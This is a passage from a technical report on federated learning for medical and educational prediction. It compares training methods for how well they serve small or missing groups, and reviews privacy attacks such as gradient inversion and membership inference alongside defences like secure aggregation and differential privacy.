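In *Centralized vs. Federated Learning for Educational Data Mining*, Tertulino (2025) used Brazil's national school tests to predict whether ninth-grade students would score above the median in mathematics. The inputs came from 11 questions on topics including family income, parents' education, gender and race. Guessing would be right half the time. A centrally trained model was right 63.96 percent of the time, while a federated one reached 61.23 percent at its best and 60.32 percent at the end of training.

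Tertulino calls the difference of 2.73 percentage points the "cost of privacy", but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of federation. The central model trained on data from about 1.7 million students, while the federated one was a different kind of model and trained on data from students at 50 randomly chosen schools. Either difference could explain the gap, and the effect of federation alone might be larger or smaller than 2.73 points. The study gives accuracy only for all students together, so it does not show whether federation helped or harmed students of any particular race.

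A simulation with five online classes shows more clearly what can happen to a small site. Hridi, Hoq and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Link Predictions Among Peers in Online Classrooms Using Federated Learning*, predicted which students would interact in a discussion forum. Four classes were large open online courses. The fifth, a programming class with 366 students at a North American university, supplied 1.2 percent of the student pairs in the data.

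| Training method | AUC, small class | Sensitivity, small class | AUC, largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central pooling | 0.58 | 28% | 0.85 |
| FedAvg | 0.61 | 37% | 0.82 |
| Best personalized method | 0.77 | 68% | 0.86 |

Pooling and FedAvg both produced a model that suited the large classes but was little better than guessing for the small one. The model did much better when each class could adapt it to its own students. This supports the concern that a small site can gain little from a joint model even when its records are used to train it. But Hridi and colleagues did not report a model trained on the small class alone, so the small class's improvement could have come mostly from its own data. The data did not include students' race, sex or income. A small class also differs from a small group of people spread across many classes, who could not easily get a model of their own.

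Research on federated learning in education continues in several directions. *Safeguarding Privacy* is a 2026 study on detecting when online students' minds wander. Tertulino and Almeida cite a 2023 project that built a federated system for predicting dropout with real institutional data, and a 2022 study that adapted models to under-represented groups of students. These projects are steps towards a working network, but a US university that wants to start one has no established example to copy.

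### How to choose

A project can work through the following steps and stop when it has what it needs.

1. Count the missing group's records and cases at each possible partner. If the partners have too few between them, collect new data.
2. Look for models that other institutions have already built. Test them on local records, separately for each group, and set a local cut-off. If several are available, try averaging their predictions before relying on any one of them.
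3. If the project needs counts, comparisons or a test of an existing model, use remote analysis. Ask about the smallest figure that each site will release, because this may rule out a subgroup test.
4. If the project needs a new model, ask each partner whether it can legally release suitable records and is willing to do so. If the partners agree, and one organization can keep the records secure, pool them. Pooling makes it easiest to find errors and test small groups.
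5. If the partners cannot or will not release records but can train a model locally, consider federated learning. Before building anything, confirm that their lawyers will approve repeated updates and that each site has the staff to take part.
6. If a partner with many people from the missing group cannot train a model, pay for the staff and equipment it needs. Leaving it out would make the network simpler but defeat the purpose of the project.

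The hypothetical hospital would probably stop at step 4. It could ask hospitals that treat many Native American patients to contribute limited data sets. It would use federation if those hospitals, or the tribes they serve, wanted to keep the records under local control.

The hypothetical university should start with borrowed models, but its nine dropouts from foster care are too few to show whether a model works for that group. Five universities with nine each could test a model on all 45 if their rules allowed them to combine the results. If the model missed most of those students, the universities would have a reason to train one together. They could pool their records if the project fit FERPA's studies exception. Otherwise, they could try federation if their lawyers agreed that the model updates didn't identify anyone.

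## Combining updates so that small groups are not outvoted

Under federated averaging (FedAvg), a small hospital barely affects the global model, even if the project exists to help its patients. The server can instead give more weight to small or badly served sites, or let each site or group have its own version of the model. Giving one site more weight usually lowers accuracy at others, and most of these methods protect sites rather than groups of patients.

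### Equal weights for the three hospitals

In the earlier example, Hospitals A, B and C had 8,000, 1,500 and 500 records and returned values of 0.40, 0.60 and 1.20 for *w*, the weight on past emergency visits. FedAvg gave C a 5 percent share of the average and produced a global value of 0.47. Suppose C treats most of the area's Native American patients. If each hospital had an equal share, the global value would be 0.73.

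Suppose also that each hospital's own value is the best one for its patients, and that using another value adds an error equal to the square of the difference between the two. At 0.47, the extra error is 0.533 at C and 0.005 at A. At 0.73, it falls to 0.218 at C and rises to 0.111 at A. Because A has 16 times as many patients, the average extra error per patient triples, from 0.033 to 0.102. FedAvg already gives the lowest average extra error here, so any single value that reduces the error at C must raise that average.

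Equal weights also make the global value less reliable. One record at C now counts as much as 16 at A, and C's 1.20 could be well off by chance. If records are equally noisy at every site, the global value is only about as precise as an estimate from 3,200 records, though the network has 10,000. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) saw signs of this problem in the experiments for *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. Equal weights gave very even accuracy across devices on the training data but less even accuracy on new data, probably because the model had overfitted to devices with few records.

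A network can also compromise by guaranteeing each site a minimum weight, an option in the textbook chapter *Federated Learning and Privacy-Preserving AI*. If C were guaranteed 15 percent of the weight and the other two sites split the rest in proportion to their records, the global value would be 0.55.

### Why differing sites pull the model apart

A small site can lose out because of how sites train locally, as well as how their updates are weighted. When each site trains for many steps on its own records, the averaged model can drift away from the one that training on pooled records would produce.

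Suppose the number of past visits varies more among C's patients, so that a wrong *w* causes four times as much error there as at A or B. Training on pooled records would take this into account and reach

$$w = \frac{0.80 \times 0.40 + 0.15 \times 0.60 + 4 \times 0.05 \times 1.20}{0.80 + 0.15 + 4 \times 0.05} = 0.57$$

FedAvg with one small step per round would reach the same value. But if every hospital trains until it reaches its own best value, the average stays at 0.47 no matter how many rounds the network runs. The drift hurts C in this example, but it would help C if a wrong value caused more error at A instead.

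FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, limits how far each site moves. In round *t*, site *k* minimizes its own average error plus a penalty:

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2$$

Here *wᵗ* is the global model that the server has just sent, and *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the global model. If *μ* is zero and every site does the same amount of training, FedProx is the same as FedAvg.

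In the example, the network would settle at 0.49 with *μ* = 2 and at 0.54 with *μ* = 20, which is much closer to the pooled value of 0.57. But a larger *μ* slows progress. With *μ* = 20, Hospital A covers only an eleventh of the distance to its own best value in each round.

FedProx also accepts partly finished training from slow sites, which could keep a clinic with old computers in the network. In tests with very different devices, it improved accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points. But it is still designed to minimize average error, so at best it gives C the influence its records would have had in a central pool.

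### Protecting the worst-served site

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, start from the observation that the people a model serves may be a different mix from the people in its training data. They train the model for the least favorable mix of sites:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

The weights *λ* add up to 1. At each step, the model's parameters change to reduce the weighted error. The server also increases each site's weight in proportion to that site's current error, then adjusts the weights so that they still total 1. If every mix of sites is allowed, the least favorable one puts all the weight on the site with the highest error, so the method minimizes the worst site's error.

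The researchers tested this on census data by predicting whether people had high incomes, treating those with and without doctorates as two sources. The model trained the ordinary way was right for 69.6 percent of people with doctorates and 82.2 percent of the others. The model trained with the agnostic method was right for 71.5 and 80.2 percent.

The gain for people with doctorates and the loss for everyone else are similar in percentage points, but the overall accuracy implies that people with doctorates made up only about 1 percent of the test set. Among 10,000 people, the method would get about two more people with doctorates right and about 200 more of everyone else wrong. A model trained only on people with doctorates was right for 73.6 percent of them, so a separate model would have served them better.

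Li, Sanjabi and colleagues offer a milder version, q-fair federated learning, which minimizes

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

where *p_k* is the site's usual share of the weight. The gradient of this sum multiplies each site's usual pull by its error raised to the power *q*. Suppose the error is 0.6 at Hospital C and 0.2 at Hospital A. A normally has 16 times C's weight. With *q* = 1 the ratio falls to 5.3, and with *q* = 2 it falls to 1.8. As C's error shrinks, so does its extra weight. Setting *q* to zero gives the FedAvg objective, and a very large *q* gives the agnostic one.

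The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in three of their simulated networks.

| Data | Average, FedAvg | Average, q-fair | Worst tenth of devices, FedAvg | Worst tenth of devices, q-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 87.3 | 87.7 | 43.0 | 69.9 |
| Tweets | 65.1 | 66.5 | 15.9 | 23.0 |
| Artificial data | 80.8 | 79.0 | 18.8 | 31.1 |

Accuracy rose substantially on the worst-served devices, with little or no drop in the average. On the census data, accuracy for people with doctorates rose from 69.9 to 74.1 percent, while the average fell from 83.2 to 82.6. Agnostic training, which Li, Sanjabi and colleagues ran on the same data, reached 73.0 percent for people with doctorates and an average of 82.5. The main drawback of the q-fair method is that a project must train several models to choose *q*, and a high *q* can slow training.

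For the three hospitals, using the original squared-distance errors, the four rules give these results:

| Rule | Global value | Extra error at A | Extra error at B | Extra error at C | Average patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.47 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.533 | 0.033 |
| q-fair, *q* = 1 | 0.63 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.328 | 0.058 |
| Equal weights | 0.73 | 0.111 | 0.018 | 0.218 | 0.102 |
| Agnostic | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.142 |

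A site can also have a high error that no model could reduce, for instance because many of its labels are wrong. The agnostic and q-fair methods would keep giving that site extra weight, which would make the model worse for the other sites. A project should check the quality of the data at the site with the highest error before it uses either method.

### Models adapted to each site

In a site-adapted method, hospitals train a model together, but each keeps a version fitted to its own records. FedPer, for example, shares most layers of a neural network and keeps the last layers local.

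In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues tested FedPer on the hypothetical hospital's problem of predicting which patients will return within 30 days. They split a public set of hospital records into artificial sites in two ways, one more uneven than the other, and also used synthetic patients.

| Method | Uneven sites, mean | Uneven sites, worst | More similar sites, mean | Synthetic patients, mean |
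|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 0.762 | 0.717 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| FedAvg | 0.806 | 0.757 | 0.842 | 0.696 |
| FedPer | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.841 | 0.680 |

FedPer helped the worst site most when the sites were uneven. It made no real difference when they were more alike, and on synthetic patients it did no better than local training. None of the sites was a real hospital with its own coding habits, so the gains might differ in practice.

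A larger test used blood counts from 25 centers in a clinical trial. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports that a site-adapted method improved AUC over local training at 24 of the 25. Centers with weaker local models tended to gain more, and the standard deviation of AUC between centers fell from 0.029 to 0.020. The researchers did not run FedAvg, so some of the improvement may come from federated training in general rather than from the site adaptation.

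Adaptation has risks too. A site with few records may fit its version of the model to chance patterns. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that fitting a model to skewed local data can amplify bias, and that averaging conflicting updates can make the global model more biased than any single site's model. Adaptation also favors the majority of a site's patients. At the hypothetical hospital, where 12 of the 1,000 returning patients are Native American, the model would mostly adapt to the other 988.

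### When a group is a minority at every site

Most methods for fair federated learning even out performance between sites, which does not necessarily help a group that is small at all of them. Suppose a group makes up 2 percent of the records at every hospital. Its share of the total weight is 2 percent however the server sets the hospital weights *λ_k*, because those weights sum to 1. The model could have the same overall sensitivity at every hospital and still miss most of the group's cases at each one.

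To protect the group, the method has to measure that group's error separately. Mohri and colleagues note that the sources in their method do not have to be sites, so a network could treat Native American patients at all hospitals as one source and everyone else as another. Each hospital would then report errors and gradients separately for the two groups, which requires reliable group labels and reveals more about small groups.

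Researchers are starting to report results this way. *FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark for federated medical imaging, gives AUC by race, language, ethnicity and gender.

### How bias spread between states

Federation can even make a model less fair to a group at sites where it used to do well. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) treated the 50 states and Puerto Rico as separate sites, each with 1,000 census records for training. Because the sites were the same size, FedAvg gave them equal weight.

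The researchers trained models to predict income, public health insurance and employment. They measured the fairness gap, which is the largest difference between groups in how often the model predicts "yes" for people with the same true outcome. A gap of 0.2 means a difference of 20 percentage points. The table gives the average gap across sites.

| Prediction and groups | Local training | Central pooling | FedAvg |
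|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

The clearest harm was in predicting income, where FedAvg raised accuracy from 73.8 to 78.5 percent but widened the gap between men and women by about a third. FedProx and several other methods showed a similar pattern.

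Chang and Shokri emphasize this result, but in four of the six comparisons FedAvg narrowed the gap about as much as pooling did. Even for income by sex, the pooled result varied enough between runs that the difference between pooling and FedAvg is uncertain. The study shows that federation can worsen a gap, but it doesn't establish that this usually happens.

The global income model was fairer than a state's own model if that model had a large gap, and less fair if the gap was small. To find out why, the researchers recalculated the global model in each round without one state's update and checked how the gap changed in other states. Updates from the most biased states widened the gap elsewhere throughout training. The least biased states narrowed it during local training, but averaging reversed this.

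Much of the gap between men and women came from 104 of the model's 1,792 parameters, the ones applied directly to a person's sex. When the researchers multiplied those parameters by 0.1, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy dropped only from 78.5 to 77.9 percent. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96. The repair was easy because sex was one of the model's inputs. If a model infers race from ZIP codes, for example, the parameters responsible may be much harder to find.

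A hospital that joins a network should therefore keep its local model and compare it with the shared model for each patient group, because the hospital's overall accuracy could rise while its results for women get worse.

### Models adapted to groups of students

Another approach gives each group its own version of the model. In *Mitigating Biases in Student Performance Prediction via Attention-Based Personalized Federated Learning* (2022), Chu, Hosseinalipour and colleagues predicted which students would pass three online engineering courses from Purdue University. They grouped students by gender, continent or age and treated each group as a site.

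Their method looks for a global model that works well after one further training step on a group's own data:

$$\min_w \sum_x F_x\big(w - \eta \nabla F_x(w)\big)$$

Here *F_x* is the average error for group *x*, and *η* is the size of the step. The global model only has to be a good starting point for all the groups, even if it suits none of them as it stands. The researchers also replaced FedAvg's weights with weights based on how far each group's model had moved from the global model.

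The table shows AUC for students from African countries, who made up 7 to 10 percent of each course.

| Training method | Fiber optics | Quantum detectors | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own data | 0.601 | 0.647 | 0.554 |
| Central pooling | 0.542 | 0.576 | 0.523 |
| FedAvg | 0.554 | 0.568 | 0.558 |
| Adapted to the group | 0.672 | 0.770 | 0.699 |

Central pooling did worse for these students than a model trained on their data alone, and FedAvg also did worse in two of the three courses. For women, FedAvg was slightly better than separate training in two courses and slightly worse in the third. The adapted model was best for women in all three courses, with AUCs of 0.653 to 0.753.

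The evidence for these gains is weaker than their size suggests. The transistor course had about 64 students from African countries, of whom only about seven passed, judging by the study's pass rates. The margins of error that Chu and colleagues report come from retraining the model with different random starting values, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few students.

The setup also differs from a network of universities, where no university holds all the women's records and no one else's. A follow-up, *Multi-Layer Personalized Federated Learning for Mitigating Biases in Student Predictive Analytics* (2022), adapts models to groups within each course, which is closer to a network where each institution has its own groups. It reports higher average performance and less variation between groups.

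### Borrowing from a larger ancestry group

A small group's model can also start from a larger group's model and learn only where the two differ. Li, Cai and Duan (2021), in *Targeting Underrepresented Populations in Precision Medicine*, used this approach, called federated transfer learning, to predict type 2 diabetes in people of African ancestry. It has three main steps:

1. Train a model on people of European ancestry at all sites.
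2. Use the records of people of African ancestry to estimate which genetic variants need different weights, and by how much.
3. Train the final model on everyone, after correcting the European data for those differences.

Instead of records, the sites send the server gradients and second derivatives for each ancestry group. The second derivatives measure how sharply the error curves around the current model, so the server needs only a few rounds of communication.

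The method works best when most variants have the same effect in both groups. Let *s* be the number of variants that matter, *h* the number whose effects differ, *N* the total number of people and *N₀* the number in the smaller group. Training on the smaller group alone gives an error roughly proportional to *s*/*N₀*. With transfer learning, the error is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{s}{N} + \frac{h}{N_0}$$

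Suppose 100 variants matter, 10 of them differ between the groups, and 5,000 of the 20,000 people are in the smaller group. Including the larger group's data then lowers the error from 0.020 to 0.007 on this scale. If all 100 variants differ, including that data raises the error to 0.025. To guard against this, the researchers added a final step that combines the new model with one trained only on the smaller group. The combined model does nearly as well as the better of the two.

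The method was tested on 20,247 people from seven US health systems, with self-reported race as a stand-in for ancestry. Training only on people of African ancestry gave AUCs of 0.52 to 0.54. Combining everyone's data without correction gave 0.55 to 0.58, and transfer learning gave 0.60 to 0.63. The improvement also appeared at Northwestern University, which supplied no training data.

An AUC of 0.63 is still weak. Li, Cai and Duan did not report the AUC for people of European ancestry, so the test does not show how much of the gap between the groups closed. They compared their method with pooled transfer learning only in simulations, where the two performed similarly unless the groups differed greatly.

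### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent medical studies mostly find that federated models match pooled ones, but few report results by group. In *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, the federated and pooled models both had an AUC of 0.646. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* reports that federated models beat local ones and did better than pooled ones at outside clinics. The researchers suspect that noisier training kept the federated models from overfitting to the original clinics. Neither result shows whether any group of patients fared worse.

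*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* gives results by sex, race, age and type of surgery for two University of Florida hospitals. The federated and pooled models had similar strengths and weaknesses. At both hospitals, the federated models' performance differed significantly between men and women for sepsis, cardiovascular complications and blood clots. Differences by race were significant only for sepsis at one hospital and for deaths at both. Age and type of surgery had larger effects, and every model did worse on heart, chest and brain surgery.

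The similar patterns suggest that federation neither caused nor closed these gaps. But two hospitals in one health system are an easy test, and a difference may have been non-significant only because the group was small. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) still lists unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the method's risks.

What federation can do for a missing group depends largely on where the group's records are.

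### If one site holds most of the group's records

Suppose Hospital C treats nearly all of the network's Native American patients. Federation gives C almost no new records of Native American patients, but it lets C's model learn from 9,500 other patients. A site-adapted model or transfer learning is probably the best choice for C, because neither requires A and B to accept a value that suits them badly. Giving C's updates extra weight makes more sense if all the hospitals must use one model.

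A and B can also benefit, since their few Native American patients might do better with C's version of the model than with A's or B's. The hospitals can test this if they have enough cases between them. The result could be disappointing, because if only C treats the group, training cannot separate differences in the patients from differences in C's equipment or record-keeping. In the diabetes study, one health system, Mount Sinai, supplied 65 percent of the people of African ancestry, but a second large site made it easier to separate patient differences from site differences.

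### If every site holds a few

Federation can help small groups the most. Twenty hospitals like the hypothetical one would have 240 returns by Native American patients between them, instead of 12 each. Averaging finished models would benefit less from those combined numbers than joint training would.

If Native American patients make up 1.2 percent of the records at every hospital, changing the hospitals' weights does not raise the group's share, so the network must give more weight to the group's records. Counting each of those records about nine times during local training raises their share of the weight to 10 percent but makes the model noisier. If all records are equally noisy, the model's estimates for patients overall would be about as precise as if the network had lost 40 percent of its records. Adapting a version of the model to the group, or using transfer learning from the other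 patients, would avoid most of that loss of precision.

Privacy rules can remove records that the network needs. In the diabetes study, four of the seven sites had between 3 and 16 people of African ancestry, and the researchers left out all 38 people at those sites because members of such small groups might be identifiable. They had more than 5,000 others, so the loss hardly mattered. If the numbers had been that small at every site, nobody from the group would have remained. Adding noise to updates to protect privacy can also hurt small groups most.

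### If no site holds any

No weighting method can help a group with no records, because any multiple of zero is zero. Agnostic training protects against poor performance only on mixes of the people already at the sites. Transfer learning fails too, since its error grows without limit as *N₀* approaches zero.

*Who Trains Matters* (2026) separates sites that miss some rounds from sites that never join. Networks can often correct for missed rounds, but sites that never join leave a lasting mismatch between the training data and the people the model will serve. If the makeup of the whole population is known, the network can give more weight to participants who resemble the missing people. This corrects the mismatch only partly, and more training rounds do not remove the remaining error.

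A model trained at many varied sites might still work for a group missing from its training data, but the network could not check this until it recruited a site that serves the group or collected new records.

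## Keeping model updates from revealing records

Federated learning keeps records at their sites, but the model updates and the finished model can still reveal information about the people in those records. In tests on medical images under realistic settings, attackers have seldom rebuilt a recognizable scan. Researchers in 2026 were far more successful at telling whether a particular scan was in the training data. Secure aggregation hides each site's update from the server, and differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the finished model. Differential privacy usually lowers the model's accuracy, sometimes most for small groups.

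### What an attacker could learn

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models often fit the records they trained on better than new ones, so an attacker who already has a copy of a record can check how well the model fits it. Membership in a readmission model's training data reveals only that someone visited the emergency department, but if a network trained a model solely on patients of HIV clinics, membership would reveal a diagnosis.

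Gradient inversion rebuilds an approximate record from a model update. If a site trained on one X-ray, its update depends on that X-ray alone, but if it trained on 500, many different sets of X-rays could have produced nearly the same update.

Memorization happens when a finished model stores details of a record so closely that someone can extract them. Rare cases are especially at risk, and McWeeney advises hospitals to test for memorization before they use a model.

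Topaloglu and colleagues distinguish leaks during training from leaks through the finished model. During training, the server's operator sees the updates, and every site sees the global model in each round. After training, anyone who can use the model can try to infer information about the training data from its outputs. Overfitted models, which fit the quirks of their training data, leak more at that stage.

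### When updates leak

In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) simulated nine hospitals training a chest X-ray model together. Eight of them had between 8 and 512 images each and trained in batches of four or eight images per step. The ninth trained on a single image, and only its updates revealed its training image. For the other eight, the images that the attack rebuilt from the updates resembled the originals less than the generic X-ray it started from did. Photographs of the retina gave the same result.

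The researchers, who all worked for NVIDIA, concluded that small training sets, small batches and few training steps per round make leakage more likely. Large models also increase the risk because they send more numbers per patient. People from small groups may be more exposed. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) cites research in which attacks of this kind disproportionately affected underrepresented groups.

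Researchers disagree about when in training the risk is greatest. Hatamizadeh and colleagues recovered clearer images in round 90 than in early rounds, while *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks worked only early on. The two teams tested different attacks and models, so a project should protect every round.

### How serious the risk is in practice

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, attacked a model trained on data from four hospitals to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Gradient inversion recovered only the rough shape of the anatomy, even with one image per batch. The rebuilt images scored at most 0.16 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. In the chest X-ray study, even images that scored about 0.5 could be unrecognizable.

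Membership inference worked much better, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 at the four hospitals. The attacker in this test already had the original scans, so the attacker learned only that a hospital had used them for training. Each hospital had just 14 to 29 patients, and a model trained on more people might leak less.

Text can leak more than images when the server's operator is dishonest. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026) assumed an operator who secretly alters the model and sees every site's unprotected updates. They exactly rebuilt 27 to 75 percent of passages that were 32 words or word fragments long. For discharge summaries, they rebuilt 65 to 70 percent with batches of 64 passages and about 28 percent with batches of 256. The reports were de-identified, so the passages contained clinical details but no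 names. The researchers describe these figures as an upper limit for networks without defenses.

Skeptics think such attacks pose little threat to a well-run network. Du and colleagues call gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They point out that many impressive results required either information a server would not normally have or a server that tampered with the model. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) had already found that a leading attack relied on two strong assumptions.

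In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested five modern image classifiers with a server that followed the rules. Only one leaked a partly recognizable image, and adding a second image to the batch stopped the leak. They tested only one image per setting, and several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company. They warn that common medical imaging models, which are often small and use low-resolution images, resemble the designs they found vulnerable. A hospital therefore cannot assume its model is safe.

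*SPEAR++* (2025) argues that it is "poorly understood when such attacks pose a realistic threat" and reports a method that largely overcomes an earlier attack's difficulty with larger amounts of data.

Much of the dispute is over whether the server's operator might tamper with the model. *Hear No Evil* (2025) reports that sites can detect tampering by checking the model's parameters before training, and argues that these attacks are therefore not a serious threat. In the radiology test, the alteration made the model about 1.4 percent larger, which a routine size check would catch. But Parampottupadam and colleagues say that current federated learning software does not require such a check, so a network has to add its own.

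A regulator's doubts can end a project before researchers settle whether model updates reveal patient records. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. In 2023, Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct. Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended as a result, though Swedish policy has since become more favorable to federated learning. The pilot used tabular patient data, so tests on images could not have resolved the authority's concern.

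### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the sites' updates without seeing any single update. Suppose three sites hold the values 4, 7 and 9. Each pair of sites secretly agrees on a number, called a mask, which one adds and the other subtracts:

| Site | Value | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
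| A | 4 | +1 | +2 | | 7 |
| B | 7 | −1 | | −1 | 5 |
| C | 9 | | −2 | +1 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The server receives 7, 5 and 8, which show only that the sites' values total 20. Real masks are random numbers from a very large range, so the value a site sends reveals nothing about the value it holds. For FedAvg, each site multiplies its update by its number of records before adding the masks, and the server divides the sum by the total number of records.

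Raggio and colleagues repeated their membership attack with secure aggregation on. At three hospitals the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the synthetic scans were as good as before. At the fourth it fell to 0.23. An attacker who reversed the attack's predictions there would score 0.77, so the result does not clearly show that the records were safe. That hospital had only 15 patients, however, so the low AUC could be due to chance.

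The protection also depends on the number of sites and whether they keep their values secret. If A and B tell the server that they hold 4 and 7, the server can work out that C holds 9. In a network of two, either site can subtract its own value from the total to find the other's.

Hiding individual updates makes it harder to notice a faulty or malicious site. When Raggio and colleagues replaced the largest hospital's training scans with pure noise, the average error elsewhere rose from 87–119 units to 740–790. Using the median of the updates instead of their average cut the error by more than 80 percent. But a server needs the separate updates to find a median, and ordinary secure aggregation provides only their sum.

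Secure aggregation does not protect the finished model. The total of 20 still goes into the global model, along with anything the model has memorized. Anyone who can use that model can attempt membership inference, even if the server never saw a separate update.

Homomorphic encryption has the same limit. It lets the server add encrypted updates without decrypting them, so only someone with the key can read the result. Topaloglu and colleagues said in 2021 that it was hard to use because it required heavy computation and lacked supporting software. NVIDIA's federated learning software now supports it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest encrypting only the most important layers of a model, which in their experience can be enough to defeat gradient inversion.

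### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. Write *M* for the training procedure, and let *d* and *d′* be two data sets that differ by one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller privacy budget, *ε* (epsilon), gives a stricter guarantee. The other term, *δ*, is a tiny allowance, often around one in a million. With *ε* = 1, if a result has a 10 percent chance without a patient's record, its chance with the record is at most about 27 percent. With *ε* = 10, the multiplier *e^ε* is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

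The usual training method works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
2. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that exceed a set length. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 0.5 stays the same.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Update the model, add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

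A project should check whether its privacy guarantee covers a record or a person. If the method clips each X-ray's contribution separately, a patient with ten X-rays can have ten times as much influence as a patient with one, and a correspondingly weaker guarantee.

Differential privacy may stop practical attacks even when its formal guarantees are weak. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller (2023) found that very large privacy budgets, which give weak guarantees, could prevent attackers from rebuilding images with a negligible loss of performance. Ziller calls it "negligent" to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 74 studies, which found that medical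 models remained useful with budgets near 10 but commonly lost accuracy with stricter budgets near 1, most of all with small and varied groups of patients.

### The cost for small groups

Noise that barely affects the signal from a large group can hide the signal from a small one. Suppose each person adds 0.5 to a sum and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A group of 1,000 people contributes 500, which is 100 times that standard deviation, while a group of 10 contributes only 5, which equals it.

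On this scale, the hypothetical hospital's 12 returns by Native American patients give a signal of 6, and twenty such hospitals give 120. If each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, the combined noise is 5 × √20, or 22.4, and the signal is 5.4 times the noise. With secure aggregation, the server never sees a separate update, so each hospital can add a smaller share of the noise. If the shares combine to a standard deviation of 5, the signal is 24 times the noise. Combining noise with secure aggregation can therefore help a small group, provided the hospitals trust one another to add their shares.

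Clipping can further lower a model's accuracy on groups with little training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to read handwritten digits with only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Differential privacy with a privacy budget of about 6 lowered accuracy on the digit 8 from 97 to 77 percent, but on the digit 2 only from 99 to 98 percent. Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on the digit 8 at 93 percent. The rare digit produced larger gradients, so clipping removed more of its signal, and the noise then hid much of what was left.

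The researchers found similar effects in other tasks. When 500 of 30,000 training faces had darker skin, a model that classified gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. They also trained a federated model to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Its overall accuracy barely changed, but it did worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words because it favored the most common words.

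Later studies show that small groups do not always lose the most. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for an underrepresented class of images and by 7 points for well-represented ones, but on two other data sets the minority did not always lose more than the majority. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, found that group size alone did not explain which kinds of generated faces got worse.

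The medical evidence is also mixed. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) reports that private training on real clinical images lowered accuracy but largely did not increase discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) concludes that the effect depends heavily on context and that most studies measured fairness at only one privacy level.

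A good starting model can greatly reduce the performance lost to privacy protection. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained classifiers on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections, using each collection separately rather than in a federation. The table gives average AUCs, including those for the age or sex group with the worst results.

| Starting model | No privacy | Budget of at most 1 | Worst group, budget of at most 1 |
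|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Trained on labeled everyday images | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Trained on unlabeled web images | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| Trained privately on other chest X-rays | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 |

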